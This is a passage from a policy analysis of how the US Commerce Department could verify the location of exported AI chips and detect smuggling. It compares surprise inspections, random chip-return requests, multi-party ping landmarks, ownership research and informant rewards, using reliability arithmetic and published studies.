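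That is far higher than engineers normally assume. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, engineers set β by expert judgment, from failure data or with a checklist. The checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training, and gives a β between 1 and 10 percent for sensors. An older checklist gives 30 percent if a system gets the worst grade on everything. Neither was designed for a sensor whose owner wants it to fail. Even for machines, the slides report criticism that the IEC 61508 scores seem arbitrary and are not explained.

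The model also assumes that a common cause disables every safeguard at once. That makes no difference with two records, but it is too pessimistic with three if the operator controls only two of them, because the model would count the third as failed even though it still works.

### Why smugglers fit the model badly

An operator that learns BIS has begun to compare ownership records with location attestations has a new reason to falsify both, whereas a valve doesn't fail more often because an engineer has installed a second one next to it. A value of β measured before BIS began comparing the records would therefore probably be too low afterwards, because operators who had falsified only one record would have either stopped or learned to falsify the other.

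Littlewood and Strigini describe further differences between attacks and accidents. Once attackers find a weakness, they may use it intensively until someone fixes it, so the failure rate can jump overnight. Attackers also choose their methods, so a check that caught 80 percent of last year's diversions may catch far fewer this year if smugglers have switched to the type it misses. Vandalism by large crowds produces enough data to predict more of it, but there is almost no data for predicting a single operation by a hostile government. For chips, BIS might eventually learn how often small resellers file false papers, but it could hardly estimate the chance that a state takes over a chipmaker's certificate system.

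The effort an attack takes matters too. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server must do about 13 times the work of breaking into one. But an attacker who finds a back door in software that all the servers run can break into the rest with little extra effort. If damage to one server can spread to the others, the attacker might need to break into only one. The government registry is like that last case, because one false entry undermines both records.

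Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks. The attacker may know exactly what will happen, but the defender has to make decisions without knowing who will attack or when. They think such models are mainly useful for comparing designs, and that some comparisons hold for a wide range of numbers. In the chip example, if one record misses some diverted chips but not all of them, adding a second record with independent errors leaves fewer hidden than adding one that fails along with the first, whatever the exact error rates.

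### No measured rates for chips

Nobody has measured how often each record fails for chips, or how often both fail together, and the percentages in the worked examples are invented. The court cases can't supply real rates, because a smuggler who falsifies both records well is the least likely to end up in court.

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between programs and can't assume a value. To illustrate how much work that takes, they explain that testers must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

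The same arithmetic applies to inspections. BIS could pick chips at random from those with two clean records and examine them in person. If it checked 4,600 and found none diverted, it could be 99 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such chips is diverted. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 100 is diverted, it would need to check about 460.

But if BIS inspected 4,600 chips in one data center, it would learn a lot about one operator and very little about the rest. To draw conclusions about operators, BIS would have to count operators instead of chips. Visiting 460 operators would be a heavy load for the few officers BIS has in Asia. The inspections would also have to be more reliable than the records they were testing, so counting labeled boxes would not be enough.

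## Checks that do not rely on the same parties

An extra check is most useful if it still works when one of the shared parties fails. The table covers seven checks and the four parties that matter most. "Yes" means the check can still reveal what it is meant to reveal when that party is corrupt or mistaken and the other three are sound. The entries are judgments, because nobody has tested these checks against a corrupt party.

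| Check | What it can reveal | Operator | Owner of record | Chipmaker | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspection with signed replies | Missing chips | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Random return requests | Missing chips | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, unless BIS has another list |
| Landmarks run by several bodies | Chips in the wrong country | If the keys are safe | If the keys are safe | No | Partly |
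| Customer and ownership research | A hidden controller | Yes | Partly | Only if someone else does it | Yes |
| Trade data | Shipments that contradict the papers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Audits of rented computing power | A restricted customer | Only with outside evidence | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards for informants | Any of these | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

No check has a plain "yes" in every column. The three checks on the chips themselves do not reveal a hidden controller, because a front company that still has its chips will pass all of them.

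### Inspections without notice

In the Super Micro case, the people who hosted the staged inspections allegedly had time to prepare. An operator has much less opportunity to stage an inspection if the inspector arrives unannounced, picks the machines and has each one sign a new random number. If a machine still replies after the inspector unplugs its rack from the outside network, it is almost certainly in the room.

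The chipmaker's cell is marked "partly" because the signature depends on the chipmaker's certificates. If the certificates are in doubt, the inspector can still give the machines a heavy calculation and time it. This would show that the computing power is there, but not that these are the licensed chips. When the registry is wrong, the inspector needs a list from another source, such as the original sellers.

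Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The inspection procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe could also give a company advance warning. It allows for unannounced visits, but the company uploads its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of its guides beforehand. BIS could require companies to keep these files up to date all year, so that a request for them would not reveal the inspection date.

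Surprise inspections don't help if inspectors go to the wrong building. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to nuclear facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. Similarly, an inspector at a declared data center can discover that chips are missing, but not where they went.

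### Asking for a chip back

A random return request requires holders to send in chips for inspection instead of hosting a visit, so a report alone can't satisfy it. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS or an accredited auditor draws serial numbers at random from the registry and tells each holder to send the named chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office within a short time, such as 24 to 48 hours. Staff there compare the chips with the export and inventory records and then return them. A late, missing or altered chip leads to an investigation or a visit.

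Let *m* be the share of a holder's chips that are missing and *n* the number that BIS asks for. If *n* is small compared with the holder's total, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of a holder's chips are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. Sixty requests work about as well for a holder with 100,000 chips as for one with 10,000, and slightly better for one with a few hundred. Small diversions are harder to find. If only 1 percent of the chips are missing, 60 requests have a 45 percent chance of including one, and BIS would need about 300 to reach 95 percent.

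This calculation assumes that BIS notices whenever a chip it requests is missing. If the holder could send convincing substitutes for half of the missing chips, the chance of detecting at least one with the original sample would fall to 78 percent.

Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on holders to be small because they think return requests would add only a small fraction to the work data centers already do to replace broken chips. This is probably true if the requests are drawn from all exported chips, but not if one holder gets 60 of them. At the replacement rate they cite, a site with 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year, so 60 requests would more than double the work. A site with 1,000 chips would have to remove about 14 times as many as usual. The rate is also based on older A100 and H100 chips. Chips in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks are harder to remove because each shares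 a liquid-cooled tray with three others.

A worldwide draw is less burdensome but reveals little about individual holders. Sixty chips drawn from a million would probably show whether 5 percent of all exported chips were missing, but there would be only a 6 percent chance that the draw included any chip from a particular holder with 1,000. BIS would do better to combine a small worldwide draw with full samples from holders it already has reason to doubt. It could also lend replacements from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, so that honest holders lose less computing time.

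The deadline works only if a holder cannot get a chip back from a forbidden place in time. Forty-eight hours seems long for countries a few hours' flight from China. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS to make shipping from an unauthorized place harder. The carrier's record of where and when it collected the parcel may be better evidence than the arrival time, and BIS could set a shorter deadline for collection.

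The receiving post needs secure storage, a standard procedure and staff who can recognize a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald call this a meaningful administrative investment and suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Reading only the label would repeat the weakness of the Super Micro audit, so the post should also have a compatible server to run the chip and check its signature. If the chipmaker's certificates were in doubt, BIS could check the chip against a fingerprint it had recorded earlier, provided fingerprints turn out to survive transport.

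The request depends most on the registry, because BIS can't select a chip that has no entry. If someone has deleted the entries for the missing 5 percent of chips, neither a sample of 60 nor one of 6,000 will find any of them. An entry that names the wrong owner is less dangerous, because BIS would ask a company that never had the chip, and an honest company would say so. BIS could remove most of this dependence by drawing the sample from the chipmaker's production list or the original sellers' files.

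### Landmarks with more than one owner

Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers run the landmark servers, but they warn that someone who controls a landmark can falsify its timings directly. If several organizations ran landmarks near the same site, one dishonest organization could do less harm.

Suppose at most *f* of these bodies are dishonest. If *f* + 1 of them report a quick reply, at least one report is honest, and one honest quick reading is enough to limit the chip's distance. Dishonest bodies could also withhold readings to make a good site look bad, so there should be 2*f* + 1 landmarks in all. To tolerate one dishonest body, a site needs three landmarks, two of which must confirm the location.

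The three could belong to the chipmaker, a university and a government agency. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, estimates that 39 to 500 landmarks are needed worldwide, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). Tripling that gives 117 to 1,500. Even three times Avellar and Grunewald's highest cost estimate for the network would be only $37.5 million a year.

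If all three bodies rent machines from one cloud company or run the same timing software, one fault could affect every landmark, even though the landmarks have separate owners. All three would also rely on the chipmaker's certificates to know that a genuine chip had replied, so adding landmarks would not change the "no" in the chipmaker's cell. The registry's cell is "partly" because landmarks can show that a chip is outside China without the registry, but they can't show whether BIS approved the site.

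The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the Chip Security Act, argues that attackers would target the network. They could flood the landmarks with traffic or manipulate delays. These attacks would cause more false alarms but would not make a distant chip appear nearby.

R Street Institute also fears that a new network path into the protected part of the chip would endanger customers' data. CSET compared three ways for a chip to sign its replies. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure, while new hardware is the most secure but doesn't work for chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, as a compromise, and R Street Institute calls this the least bad of the three. The risk to customers' data is a reason to have outsiders try to break into the firmware before Commerce requires it.

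### Customers, shipments and rented computing

Researching a buyer's owners is one of the few checks that could expose a front company whose chips are all where they are supposed to be. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for high-risk sales, the exporter would collect the buyer's shareholdings, executives, data-center addresses and intended use, then check them against government blacklists. Automated services could search for hidden links, but they miss owners who are not in their data. The check also works mainly before a sale and can't monitor what happens afterwards.

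A researcher might have learned a lot about Megaspeed before anyone shipped it billions of dollars of hardware. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. Four days earlier, its ownership had passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang to a new Singapore company, three weeks after Commerce tightened its controls on companies with headquarters in China. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. These facts don't prove that Megaspeed was a front, but together they were a good reason to ask who controlled it before shipping the hardware.

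The seller is not always the best party to ask because it gains from the sale, and McGuire thinks the congressional hearings pointed to "a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia". One seller's refusal also may not keep a buyer from getting chips. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving them from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia put it on the "no sell" list in June 2025. McGuire suggests that one source may have been Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the trade blacklist. If sellers had to report such refusals to BIS, it could warn other sellers.

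Trade data can show what happened to chips after they were sold. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), the C4ADS study, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace three likely routes for restricted chips, including acquisitions by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. The Chinese records are especially useful because neither the exporter nor the front company writes them. But customs declarations usually rely on the importer's description of the goods and may not identify individual chips. Trade data is therefore more useful for finding suspicious companies than for locating a particular chip.

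An audit of rented computing power asks who uses the chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had taken the position since 2009 that its export rules did not cover the provision of computing power. The November rule narrowed that position, so there is now a limit for auditors to check. Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote before the rule, suggest a calculation for each customer:

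computing used = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × active time × number of chips

This gives the total work done over a period. The November limit is on capacity, so an auditor could leave out time and usage and add up the processing performance of the chips assigned to each customer.

Avellar and Grunewald would have the provider compare each customer's usage with the total hours it billed, but both figures come from the provider's own logs and bills and could be wrong together. Outside evidence might include customers' bank payments or readings from a power meter that the provider doesn't control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes such power sensors, but lists their design and manufacture among the work still to be done. Because a provider sees only its own share of a customer's computing, Avellar and Grunewald also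 want cloud companies to exchange information, as banks do to detect fraud.

### Rewards for informants

A large diversion needs people to pack, drive, label and keep accounts, and any of them could report it. If each of 20 people had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64 percent. Real accomplices' decisions are not independent, because they may be relatives or fear the same boss. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

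The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines the US government collects because of their information. The Senate passed it unanimously in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also give informants confidentiality and protection against retaliation, and the fines would pay for the whole program.

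As of December 5, 2026, the bill was not law, and there were no reports of a House vote. It also does not seem to be among the chip measures moving with the defense bill. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) counts three under consideration, including the Chip Security Act. McGuire also expects three to pass by the end of the year and names the AI Overwatch Act, which covers Blackwell sales, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

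A $100 million fine would bring an informant $10 million to $30 million, but only if the government collects it. An American seller can probably pay, but a front company abroad may have no money left, so a warehouse worker there could take a serious risk and receive no reward.

Informants are also less likely when few people need to know about the scheme. One official with access could alter the registry alone, and the BIS staff best placed to notice the change might get no reward, because the bill excludes federal employees acting within the scope of their duties. Reports would go to BIS, where a corrupt official might see them first, so an informant should be able to send a copy to another agency.

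### The Georgetown study beside the ratings

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the study. The study requires a location method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It reviewed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by GPS, by the networks a chip connects to, and by pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

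The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. But Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations and calls inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up on a suspicion.

Avellar and Grunewald rated methods by how reliably they would detect violations by three kinds of opponent: state-linked organizations with ample resources, companies that buy through shells, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. "High" means the method is difficult for all three to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent can get around it, and "low" means an opponent with moderate resources can defeat it alone.

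| Method | Avellar and Grunewald | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Ping-based location check | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Random return request, or mail-in inspection | High | Falls short on security |
| Video inspection | Medium | Falls short on security |
| Customer research, and audits of that research | Medium | Not a location method |
| Audit of rented computing power | Medium | Not a location method |
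| Comparison of declared use with line of business | Low | Not a location method |

Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET mainly about chips that holders send in, assuming that CSET's mail-in inspections are much the same as return requests. Who is right probably depends on how staff inspect the chips. CSET's doubts are justified if staff only read a serial number, but Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating is easier to defend if staff run the chip and check its signature.

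Their "high" rating for pings seems generous. The opponents they consider include a state-linked organization, and they acknowledge that opponents can manipulate delays or take over landmarks. They say the ratings are their own judgment, not test results. They also rated each method alone, so two methods rated "high" could still fail for the same reason.

It is unclear whether CSET's model allowed for collusion, for example between an operator and an auditor, since Tavenner's interview does not mention it. If the model left it out, the comparison is still useful for choosing a first check but much less useful for choosing a second. Suppose smugglers have diverted 5,000 chips. Pings find 3,000 of them for $6 million, or $2,000 each, and inspections find 1,000 for $20 million, or $20,000 each. Pings are clearly the better purchase, but the value of adding inspections depends on how many of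 those 1,000 chips the pings missed. Inspections add nothing if pings had already found all 1,000, but if pings missed them all, inspectors have found chips that more pings might never find, however much was spent on them.

Inspections are not always more reliable than pings when parties may collude. A bribed auditor could pass an empty site even though its missing chips would fail a ping. Inspections do better when an operator uses copied keys to pass a ping, because an honest inspector would find that the chips are not there.

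### Cost, staff, consent and secrecy

Cost is the easiest objection to answer because the chips are so expensive. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, taking 60 chips out of use for a week would cost their holder about $20,000. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, estimates that regular audits would add negligible cost to exports as valuable as AI chips. The amount of smuggling also makes some expense easier to justify. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

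BIS has more trouble finding staff. Grunewald and Fist counted six officers in Asia. If each did nothing but visit one site a week for 46 weeks, they would cover 276 sites a year. Congress raised BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 23 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, but visiting every site would require a much larger increase in officers.

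Grunewald proposes that private auditors do most of the visits. BIS would accredit and oversee them, and importers would have to hire one. McGuire sees Nvidia's record as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. The two positions are compatible if the auditors are independent of the sellers, but an auditor that the importer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. With six officers, BIS could assign auditors at random, collect the fees itself and repeat a few of their inspections without warning.

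Foreign governments may refuse to let American inspectors in. Hoefer argues that location tracking would need vast infrastructure and a degree of international cooperation that does not exist. BIS can get some of that cooperation from buyers by making compliance with inspections and return requests a condition of the license, and under the November rule it has many more licenses to which it can attach conditions, including those for Malaysia and Singapore. A buyer that refuses would get no more chips. License conditions do not override local law, and they have little effect on a buyer that already has all the chips it wants. A host country may accept a return request more readily than an inspection because no American official enters the data center, though it might still object to an embassy collecting hardware.

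Companies also worry that checks will expose their secrets. Avellar and Grunewald class on-site inspections as invasive, return requests as relatively invasive and pings as not invasive. An inspector may see how a company arranges its servers, and an audit of rented computing power shows who rents it and how much they use. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund proposes that companies hold the location data, which protects their secrets but leaves the evidence with companies that may be at fault. If several bodies ran the landmarks, each could keep its own timings under a code number for the chip, and BIS could ask for the owner's name only when a chip failed the check.
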